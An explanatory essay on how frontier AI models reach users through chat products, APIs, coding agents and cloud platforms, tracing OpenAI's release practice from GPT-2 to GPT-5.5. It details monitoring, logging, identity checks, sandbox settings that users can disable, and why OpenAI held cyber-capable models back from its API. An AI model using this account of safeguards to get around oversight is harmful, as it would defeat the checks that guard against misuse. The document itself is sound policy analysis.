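# How frontier AI models reach their users through APIs, coding agents and chat products

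## How chat products, APIs and coding agents give access to the same model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, programs that take in text or images and produce text, code or instructions for other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and usually keep the weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves) on servers that they or their partners run. Users send requests to these servers and get answers back without having a copy of the model. The route a request takes is called an *access channel*.

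Users reach frontier models through four main channels. A *chat product* is the model developer's own application for the general public, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app. An *API*, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its outputs, usually at a price per token (a chunk of text, about three-quarters of an English word). A *coding agent* is a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. A *cloud platform*, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, offers another company's model to customers through their accounts with the platform.

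Chat products, APIs and coding agents overlap, since a coding agent may reach its model through an account with the chat product, the API or a cloud platform. The model's developer can open these channels in any order and to different people. The developer also sees different information in each channel about who is using the model and for what purpose, so the choice of channel affects safety as well as sales.

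### One request, four routes

Suppose a programmer has a billing program that charges some customers twice, and wants a model to find the bug.

In ChatGPT, the programmer pastes the code into a text box. OpenAI's servers add a *system prompt*, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) describes as text instructions that go to the model along with every query. OpenAI writes the system prompt, though users can add standing preferences. OpenAI also picks the tools, such as web search, and if the model runs the billing program to see what happens, it does so on OpenAI's machines. The answer comes back as text, and the programmer copies the correction into the real program. OpenAI normally knows the user's account, including an email address, earlier conversations and perhaps a payment card, but not always, because since April 2024 people have also been able to use ChatGPT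 without logging in. OpenAI keeps the conversation until the user deletes it, and it can close the account.

With the Codex command-line tool, the programmer types the request in the folder that holds the billing program, without pasting anything. Codex sends the request to OpenAI with a system prompt that OpenAI wrote. The model replies with a command, such as a search for every line that charges a card, and Codex runs it on the programmer's computer and returns the result. This repeats until the model has edited the faulty lines and run the tests. OpenAI supplies the model's basic tools, and the user can connect others.

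The limits on those commands come from software on the user's machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes two separate controls. The sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces. In the usual mode, Codex can edit files in the current project and run routine commands there, and network access is off by default. The approval policy determines when Codex must get the user's consent before crossing that boundary. A user can turn off both controls by setting the sandbox to full access and the approval policy to "never", so they protect users from an agent's mistakes but do much less to stop a user who wants to do harm.

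Programmers can sign in to Codex with either a ChatGPT login or an API key, a secret code that identifies an API account. OpenAI's *Authentication* explains that this choice determines which administrators' controls and data rules apply. A ChatGPT login brings the permissions and retention settings of the user's ChatGPT workspace, while an API key brings those of the API organisation. Large companies on ChatGPT plans can retrieve audit logs of Codex tasks through OpenAI's Compliance API. Administrators can also require one login method or restrict staff to one workspace, and Codex then logs out anyone whose credentials do not match. Codex does not need an OpenAI model. A user can connect it to another provider or to a model on their own computer, and in the latter case OpenAI has no part in the exchange.

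OpenAI has used the name Codex for both a model and a coding agent. The 2021 model was a descendant of GPT-3, trained further on public code, and it powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion product. OpenAI withdrew it from general API use in 2023. In April 2025 it gave the name to the coding agent, which began as only a command-line tool, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). An editor extension, a desktop app and a cloud version followed, and in 2026 OpenAI began to merge Codex into the ChatGPT app. Some models, such as GPT-5-Codex, are tuned for the agent. In *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, the software developer Simon Willison suggested treating Codex as a brand name for the whole family of coding models and tools. In writing from 2025 onwards, "Codex" alone usually means the agent, and tuned models have a version number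 in their names.

Now suppose the programmer uses a code-review service from a small start-up, which passes requests to an OpenAI model over the API. The start-up writes the system prompt, such as "You review billing software", and chooses the tools. It can write its own tools or use ones that OpenAI hosts. When the start-up writes a tool, the model only outputs a function's name and its input values, and the start-up's software decides whether to run the function. The API page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model from autumn 2026, lists a hosted shell for running commands, a code interpreter, web search and control of a computer's screen. The page also gives prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request that sends 20,000 tokens of billing code and gets 3,000 tokens back costs the start-up about 35 cents.

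OpenAI's customer here is the start-up, and the programmer is an *end user* whom OpenAI may not be able to identify. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for API customers, advises them to make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. It also recommends, but does not require, a safety identifier, which is a stable code for each end user that the start-up makes by scrambling a username or email address. OpenAI can always block the start-up, which can itself block individual users. The guide presents safety identifiers partly as a way to reduce the chance that one person's misuse disrupts access for everyone else at the organisation. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Some customers have a zero-data-retention agreement,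 under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request.

A cloud platform puts another company between the customer and the model's developer. A bank's engineer might send the same billing code to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, under the bank's existing contract. The bank writes the system prompt and picks the tools, and the commands run on the bank's systems or in its cloud account. How much the model's developer can see may differ even between models in the same catalogue. Microsoft has long hosted OpenAI's models on its own servers, with its own abuse monitoring, and told customers that their prompts did not reach OpenAI. But when Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to Foundry in November 2025, the requests ran on Anthropic's infrastructure.

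| | ChatGPT | Codex command-line tool | Start-up's product on the API | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the system prompt | OpenAI; users can add preferences | OpenAI; users can add project instructions | The start-up | The cloud customer |
| Who chooses the tools | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies a basic set; users can add more | The start-up | The cloud customer, from what the platform supports |
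| Where commands run | OpenAI's servers | The user's computer, in a sandbox by default | The start-up's servers, or OpenAI's for hosted tools | The customer's systems or cloud account |
| Who knows the user's identity | OpenAI, if the user has logged in | OpenAI knows the ChatGPT account or the API key's owner | The start-up; OpenAI may get only a code | The customer; the platform knows the customer |
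| What the logs hold | Conversations, until the user deletes them | Prompts and outputs, under ChatGPT's rules or the API's | Prompts, outputs and classifier results, by default up to 30 days at OpenAI; also the start-up's own records | Whatever the platform's terms and the customer's settings provide; the developer's view varies |
| Who can cut the user off | OpenAI or a workspace administrator | OpenAI or an administrator | The start-up; OpenAI can cut off the whole start-up | The customer or the platform; the developer can withdraw the model |

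### Why behaviour changes with the channel

The programmer can get four different answers even if the weights are identical in all four columns. The most obvious reason is the system prompt, which can tell a model to be brief, to refuse a subject or to keep working without stopping for questions. Each channel's system prompt has a different author. Prompts also vary within a channel. Willison found that Codex gave GPT-5-Codex a notably shorter system prompt than it gave other models.

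Users may not be talking to the model they think they are. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that assessed each message and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. API customers had no router and named the model they wanted. According to *Codex CLI's Two Worlds* (2026), a practitioner's guide, the models listed in Codex depended on whether people signed in with ChatGPT or with an API key. The two lists diverged further on 12 June 2026, when OpenAI removed the GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT login also gave access to Codex-Spark, which an API key did not.

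Products also add filters around the model. An API customer can run OpenAI's free moderation service over its traffic, build its own filter, or add nothing beyond what OpenAI already runs. Microsoft has by default applied its own content filters to the OpenAI models on its cloud, so a refusal there may come from Microsoft's software rather than the model.

GPT-6 Astra's API page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, which control how much the model works through a problem before it answers. API customers can also supply the whole conversation history with a request, including invented model replies. ChatGPT users have no comparable way to insert such replies. Where the developer offers dated snapshots, API customers can keep using one version of a model, while ChatGPT users get the current version. Chatterji and colleagues mention occasional updates to both the weights behind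 ChatGPT and its system prompt.

Safety test results for a model in one set-up may not hold in another. Suppose a laboratory measures how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, using the API with no system prompt and low reasoning effort. The same model in ChatGPT might do better because of its filters, or worse because web search supplies a detail that the model lacked. A coding agent can also run a command, detect that the attack failed and try again, which a test of single answers would miss. Test results therefore need to be reported with the channel, version, system prompt, tools and effort level, because without those it is hard to say which users they cover.

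The best public figures on how large the differences are in practice come from Anthropic (2026), the June report in its Economic Index series on how people use Claude. The report drew on continuous samples of traffic from that spring. Anthropic used an automated classifier to rate how much each session left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kind of output. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

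Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher even among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the gap between channels. Opus, Anthropic's most capable widely used class of model at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the others. People were not assigned to products at random, and those who choose a coding agent may simply like to delegate. Still, the figures show that the same family of models works under much looser supervision in Claude Code than in the other channel, so a test built on chat conversations would not represent the conditions in Claude Code.

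### Who uses which channel, and for what

ChatGPT has by far the broadest reach of any channel with good data. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users in August 2026. The most detailed account of what they do with it comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used automated classifiers to sort one message from each. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 4.2% of messages in the sample concerned programming. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use.

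The sample covers logged-in adults on personal plans. It excludes company accounts, people who opted out of model training and accounts that OpenAI had banned, so it is a poor guide to misuse. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but also excludes company plans and Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably understates technical work.

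Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in three groups over the 28 days to mid-June 2026. Fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of that group's output tokens. In outside organisations, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of tokens. Among OpenAI's own workers, it produced 99.8%. Codex is therefore a niche product by number of users, but already the main one in organisations by tokens. Tokens are arguably the better measure of how much work the model does, though an agent that reads and rewrites files uses them faster than an ordinary chat does.

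Codex is also used by people who aren't programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, about 20% of whom were knowledge workers rather than developers. According to OpenAI's summary of the Codex study, 25.6% of sampled individual users had, by May 2026, made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex used an outside tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT, which shows that ChatGPT is also used for more than chat.

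Of the two companies whose studies are cited here, only Anthropic compares a chat product with an API. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from the Claude app and its API between 5 and 12 February 2026. API use was more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks making up 33% of traffic, compared with 19% in the app. Coding was moving from the app to the API. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% in the app.

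The companies' data agree less closely on automation, meaning sessions in which the user hands over a task and contributes little else. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of business use of the API as automated, compared with about half of app use. In a January report on data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) still found automation dominant in the API. By February the automated share of API traffic had dropped sharply. A likely reason is Claude Code, which had become a large part of the sampled API traffic and splits one coding job into many small calls that the classifier labels separately. If so, the drop reflects what Anthropic counts as "API" as much as what businesses do. The API figures also cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform.

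### Previews, general availability and risk thresholds

Developers also decide who may use a model through each channel. In a *limited preview*, the developer gives a model to selected customers only, either before a wider release or instead of one. *General availability* means that any customer who accepts the standard terms and pays can use it. Both terms describe access through a particular channel, since a model may be available in one before another. Willison called GPT-5-Codex "half-released" when OpenAI launched it in September 2025. Codex users could use it immediately in the command-line tool, the editor extension and the cloud agent, while OpenAI promised API customers that it would come soon.

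Customers can have unequal access even to a generally available model. OpenAI moves API customers into higher usage tiers as they spend more. For GPT-6 Astra, the lowest listed tier allows 1 million tokens a minute and the highest allows 40 million. The difference is irrelevant to someone fixing one billing program, but it could matter a good deal to someone scanning thousands of programs for weaknesses.

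OpenAI ties its release decisions to its Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds for dangerous capability. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented new routes to such harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

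The thresholds are based on what a model can do and are the same in every channel. The safeguards vary by channel, since OpenAI can check a ChatGPT user's account history but may know a start-up's customer only by an ID string. The same model can therefore be ready for release in one channel but not in another.

By contrast, anyone who has a model's downloadable weights can run it on their own hardware, rewrite its system prompt and remove its refusals. The developer cannot see or log their requests, or cut off their access.

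## GPT-3 and the first Codex, released through an API

In 2019 OpenAI was still publishing the weights of its language models, but it hesitated to release GPT-2 in full. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model, training data and training code.

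The company called this an experiment and admitted that some other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to gain time for a debate about what AI developers should publish. In May it adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time. It released a model with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while selected research partners studied the bigger versions. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

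OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists "minimal evidence of misuse so far" as one of the reasons. That was weak evidence, because OpenAI could not see how people used the copies they had downloaded. In May, it had listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" among the things it had to weigh. The staged release let OpenAI choose when each version came out, but gave it no control over the model afterwards.

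### The GPT-3 API and its application review

OpenAI released GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, through an API instead of publishing its weights. The API opened to selected customers in a private beta on 11 June 2020. In the launch post, *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Sales would help pay for research, and few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves. The API would also let the company respond to harmful uses by adjusting access, which it could not do with an open-source model.

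Developers in the beta could experiment, but they needed a second approval to launch a product. Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, explains that an application counted as live once it had more than five users, even if they all worked at the same company. Developers who launched without approval could lose their API key without warning. According to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, the review form asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and plans for growth. OpenAI's reviewers wanted to know who the end users were, how the developer would deal with misuse and, above all, how open-ended the product was. They considered a tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject much riskier than one with a narrow purpose.

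The developer could narrow a product's purpose through the prompt. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a mathematics chatbot. Its software puts each user's question after a few sample exchanges, including one in which the bot declines to answer a question about politics. The developer hopes that GPT-3 will continue the pattern. OpenAI could check the prompts sent through the API to see whether the developer had kept to the approved purpose. It also set token quotas and request rate limits for customers, and offered them a free filter for detecting unsafe content.

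By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the API was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On 18 November 2021, the company ended the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, though it still reviewed applications before they went live. It also banned some categories of content entirely, such as adult material, because its system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses.

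Developers had GPT-3 for almost two and a half years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, on a successor model, in November 2022. The public could use GPT-3 during that time, but mostly through other companies' products. API customers got the model behind ChatGPT only on 1 March 2023, three months after the chat product launched. In the announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI also ended its pre-launch review of developers' applications, which it said better automated monitoring had made possible. Snap, one of the first customers, built a customisable chatbot for Snapchat subscribers, although in 2021 OpenAI had discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots.

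### Did review before launch catch the misuse that mattered?

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI's account of its first two years of running the API, reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared its guidelines and detection systems mainly for misleading political content and, for Codex, malware. Much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common, and it was slower to act where it had no clear policy.

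As a precaution, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs, because people running past influence operations had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts that boost misleading content might be the greater risk.

A more basic limitation of review was that reviewers assessed a developer's plan before most end users had typed anything. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by the start-up Latitude, is the clearest example. Players typed what their characters did, and GPT-3 continued the story. OpenAI knew the product well because it had given Latitude early access and featured the game in its marketing. In April 2021, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were getting the game to generate sexual stories involving children, according to a Wired article reproduced by the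 AI Incident Database.

OpenAI then used the control that the API gave it. According to Latitude's account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, OpenAI changed its content policy and made the start-up choose between building its own filter very quickly and accepting OpenAI's, which would have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude agreed with the new rule but rushed out a filter because it believed OpenAI might shut it down.

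In this case, monitoring found the problem and the threat of losing access forced a response, while review had done neither. Review may still have helped by deterring people who never applied. When OpenAI dropped it, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of applications. This could mean that the process added little, or that developers who had read the rules applied only with products that met them. The 2022 account does not separate misuse in approved applications from misuse by people who were only experimenting, and the hundreds of cases are only the ones OpenAI detected. Still, nothing in the company's account suggests that review caught the kinds of misuse that surprised OpenAI, and a form about intended uses was unlikely to catch them.

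### The first Codex, and three days' notice

OpenAI again used a private beta for its 2021 Codex model. GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex, had appeared as a technical preview in June of that year. On 10 August, OpenAI opened an improved version of the model to API customers, free of charge. According to ZDNet's *OpenAI says 'Hello, World!' with private beta for Codex code generation tool*, applicants gave their name, email address, GitHub profile and a description of what they hoped to build. In its launch post, OpenAI (2021) wrote that GPT-3 could affect the world only through the people who read its output. Codex wrote working code, so people could use it to command any software that had an API in English.

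On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed customers that it would end support for the Codex API that Thursday. The email, which a developer posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, advised them to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo. One developer could not simply switch because their prompts ran to more than 5,000 tokens, which Codex could accept but which exceeded GPT-3.5 Turbo's limit of 4,096. Another still had Codex in a live product and wanted more time.

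Researchers need the exact model used in an earlier study to check its results. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, counted 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. If a later model gave different results, nobody could tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model had caused the difference.

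OpenAI defended itself by saying that Codex had always been a free, limited beta with strict usage limits. After the criticism, chief executive Sam Altman promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan objected that OpenAI would decide who counted as a researcher, and that the access would last only for an unspecified "limited period". OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a second shutdown date for the main Codex model, 4 January 2024, which is presumably when researchers' access ended.

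The defence is reasonable to a point, because a free beta comes with no promise that it will last. But Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision a strategic mistake that was weakening developers' confidence in OpenAI as a platform. Microsoft promised in *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* that cloud customers who had already deployed the same Codex model could keep using it until July 2024, more than 15 months after OpenAI's cut-off.

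OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. A model offered on the terms of the 2021 beta would probably count as a preview model.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, used GPT-3 as an early example of what he called *structured access*. Under this approach, the developer lets people use a model through a controlled interface and prevents them from altering or copying it to get round the controls.

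1. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A provider can lend out the tool without handing over the file.
2. Publishing part of the information about a model does not separate good uses from bad ones. People end up with too little to use the model at all, or with enough to use it for anything, and the developer cannot take the information back.
3. Safety features in a published model are fragile, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove them.
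4. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor use, restrict what each customer does and revoke access. It can also change the rules as it learns more.

Shevlane concludes from these premises that developers worried about misuse should generally offer models through cloud services instead of publishing them. He illustrates the second premise with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers feared offensive outputs, so they published the model without the code that produced its text. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, and with that code they could get everything the model could produce. He also classes GPT-2's staged release as selective disclosure, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at fake news.

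The first three premises are hard to dispute, although the third is a matter of degree, since Shevlane surveys technical methods that make published models harder to retrain. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which describes only what a provider is *able* to do. That ability prevents harm only if the provider notices the misuse, which took OpenAI months in the case of AI Dungeon, and if would-be abusers cannot download an equally good model elsewhere. GPT-2 was replicated within six months, so the second condition can fail quickly. Shevlane also considers that customers could get around the controls by training a copy of the model on its outputs, and he suggests query quotas as a partial defence.

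### Concentrated power and limited research

Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access gives AI companies a great deal of power, which they may use badly or for commercial ends. The Codex withdrawal showed that a provider can revoke access for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI also treated customers differently for business reasons. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while tens of thousands of others had applied for access to the API (OpenAI, 2020).

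His first reply is that governments or independent bodies can set the rules for access, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already made a more specific proposal, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets a model early. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that they would lose their access over unflattering findings. Both proposals describe how structured access could work, but during the GPT-3 beta OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and heard the complaints.

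Shevlane also doubts that publishing weights spreads power, because each user can run the model as they like but has no say in how anyone else uses it. Less powerful people don't always benefit either, since an employee cannot turn workplace surveillance software on their employer. This argument is persuasive for surveillance but less so for a coding model. A small company with its own copy of Codex would have gained no influence over OpenAI, but it could have kept using the model despite the email of 20 March.

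The other main objection is that an API gives outside researchers too little information. Those with only *black-box* access can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot examine the model's internal workings. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites an argument by Stephen Casper and colleagues that evaluations based only on such access can mislead, because they give incomplete information about the flaws they find. The provider also decides which researchers get access. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme, admitted a very small number and gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

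Shevlane proposes building better interfaces. A researcher could send the provider a tool for analysing the model's internals, and the provider would run it and return the results. Alternatively, trusted researchers could get deeper access if they agreed to keep the design secret. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also favours structured access for academics, most of whom cannot afford to train comparable models, but warns that such access could entrench inequalities between institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred openly published models for work that others need to reproduce, though they acknowledged that publication raises other issues.

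Providers have been slow to build what Shevlane described. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators often still have only black-box access through an API, at the developer's discretion, and that access to model internals remains highly limited. Better interfaces alone would not be enough. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and time to test it, and a developer can provide one of these generously and withhold the others.

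## GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, held back from the API

In 2020, OpenAI chose an API out of caution, because it could sell access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights. By late 2025, it also had a coding agent and a very large number of ChatGPT users, and it often released models through the API last. From September 2025 to April 2026, it released at least four models to paying ChatGPT subscribers first, and API customers waited between one day and almost four weeks for them.

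| Model | Codex, with a paid ChatGPT plan | ChatGPT's chat window | API | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | Not offered | 23 September 2025 | 8 days |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | Not offered | 14 January 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Not offered | 24 February 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026, paid plans only | 24 April 2026 | 1 day |

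The launch dates come from OpenAI's announcements and the API dates from OpenAI's *Changelog*. Paid ChatGPT subscribers could use the first three models only in Codex. When one subscriber could not find GPT-5.3-Codex in the ChatGPT app, someone in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* explained that it was not there. GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model, so OpenAI put it in both ChatGPT and Codex.

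OpenAI released some models to API customers without delay, including GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A week later it launched GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for coding, but API customers had to wait 27 days for access.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave no reason for the first gap. Its *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) discusses GPT-5-Codex's safeguards, including those against biological and chemical misuse, but does not connect them to the API delay.

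In December OpenAI did connect the wait for API access to safety. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) describes the model as the company's strongest yet at cybersecurity, though still below the High threshold. OpenAI was already planning as if each new model might reach that threshold, and wrote that it was working towards "safely enabling" API access in the coming weeks. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex*, a developer feared that the model would be the "test-case for locking models away from general availability". Another user replied that OpenAI had officially announced an API release, which followed in January.

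OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI used three kinds of cyber test, and no earlier model had passed its thresholds on all of them. In one test, which involves attacking simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attack challenges designed by the security company Irregular. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

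The High rating did not by itself prevent an API release, because the Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards in any channel. But several of OpenAI's safeguards depended on knowing the user. People had to log in to use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI counted strikes against each account. Those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) said only that OpenAI was working to "safely enable" API access soon.

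OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 High, and the model completed 14 of the same 15 scenarios. This time the company was more explicit about the API. *Introducing GPT-5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) states that "API deployments require different safeguards" and that OpenAI was working with partners and customers on the requirements for serving the model at scale. API access to the model opened the next day, and OpenAI updated the system card to describe the additional safeguards.

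### What the API lacks

OpenAI did not explain in the launch post what made the API different. The table separates documented differences from guesses about why those differences could justify a delay.

| | What is documented | Why it could justify a delay (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Subscribers had to log in to use GPT-5.3-Codex's most advanced cyber abilities. API customers can attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, but need not. | Someone whom OpenAI had banned could return through another company's product. |
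| Account history | OpenAI tracks risk over time for each account. One API account can carry the requests of many people. | One person's pattern of attacks is harder to find among everyone else's requests. |
| Records | Some API customers have zero-data-retention agreements. | Investigators may have nothing to read after an alert. |
| Volume | Consumer plans limit use in each five-hour window. API limits rise with spending. | An attacker could scan much more software. |
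| Surrounding software | Codex starts in a sandbox without network access. API customers can build their own agents. | OpenAI does not control what the agent may do. |

Account history matters because OpenAI's automated monitor raises many false alarms. When OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult examples, only about a quarter of the model answers it flagged were high-risk or harmful. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, but many flags from one person are much stronger evidence. OpenAI can look for this pattern in a ChatGPT account, but it may need the customer's help to find it in the API.

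Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that full API access would have let people automate GPT-5.3-Codex at scale. The API version of GPT-5.5 could also take in 1 million tokens at once, compared with 400,000 in Codex, so it could examine more code in one request. However, some Codex users could also work at high volume, because one type of business seat listed in *The Complete Codex CLI Pricing Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) gave access to Codex with no rate limits.

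The sandbox is probably the weakest reason, since subscribers can turn it off.

The safeguards that OpenAI added for the GPT-5.5 API mostly concern identity and records. In the updated system card, OpenAI describes the safety identifier and special arrangements with customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity work or serve coding products. Under these arrangements, either OpenAI preserves content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk, or OpenAI and the customer share information about threats. OpenAI kept its existing approach for most customers, who do little cyber work. The API therefore did have different safeguards, as OpenAI had claimed, but the new ones applied to a minority of customers. The remaining work at launch was probably to settle terms with those customers, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

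OpenAI was evidently willing to offer GPT-5.3-Codex through another company's product before it opened the model to every API customer. GitHub began rolling the model out in its Copilot coding assistant on 9 February (GitHub, 2026), four days after launch and 15 days before the general API opened. Copilot's users have GitHub accounts, and administrators of business plans had to enable the model. The early Copilot release fits the safety explanation, since GitHub could identify its users, but Microsoft's ownership of GitHub and its long partnership with OpenAI may also have helped.

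### Computing capacity and the promotion of Codex

A shortage of computing power could also have caused the delays. In the forum thread *GPT-5.5 is here! Available in the API, Codex and ChatGPT today*, a developer quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who expected "a world of compute scarcity". However, the developer was explaining why GPT-5.5 was priced at twice as much as GPT-5.4, not why it was delayed.

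A capacity shortage might explain part of the wait for GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex. It is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI is unlikely to have solved a serious shortage overnight. OpenAI could also have opened the API with low rate limits. Copilot's customers got GPT-5.3-Codex within a week, which is odd if OpenAI was short of capacity for it.

The evidence that OpenAI wanted to promote Codex is stronger. The company held GPT-5-Codex back from the API for eight days without citing safety. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed "delayed access to new models" as an ordinary feature of using Codex with an API key, alongside the lack of cloud-based features such as automatic code review on GitHub. Delays also affected competing coding tools. GPT-5.2-Codex was limited to Codex until its API release, so developers who wanted it had a reason to switch from tools such as Cursor and Windsurf.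 Both had added the model by the time The Decoder covered the release.

Danger alone does not easily explain the lengths of the gaps. The longest, 27 days, was for a model that OpenAI rated below High, and the shortest was for GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four. Safety could still explain the gaps if OpenAI needed several weeks to build its safeguards the first time and could then reuse them. The December gap also included the holidays. Promotion does not easily explain the gaps either, because OpenAI still had a reason to favour Codex in April but gave it only one day's lead.

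I would not want to rest much on four releases, and a mixture of motives is the most plausible reading. 

Commercial motives or ordinary launch logistics are enough to explain why OpenAI held GPT-5-Codex back from the API. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards were probably a real constraint on API access, because OpenAI had built them around logged-in accounts. For GPT-5.5, the API safeguards were probably almost ready, and OpenAI chose not to delay the whole launch by a day to wait for them.

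### How Willison reached GPT-5.5 without the API

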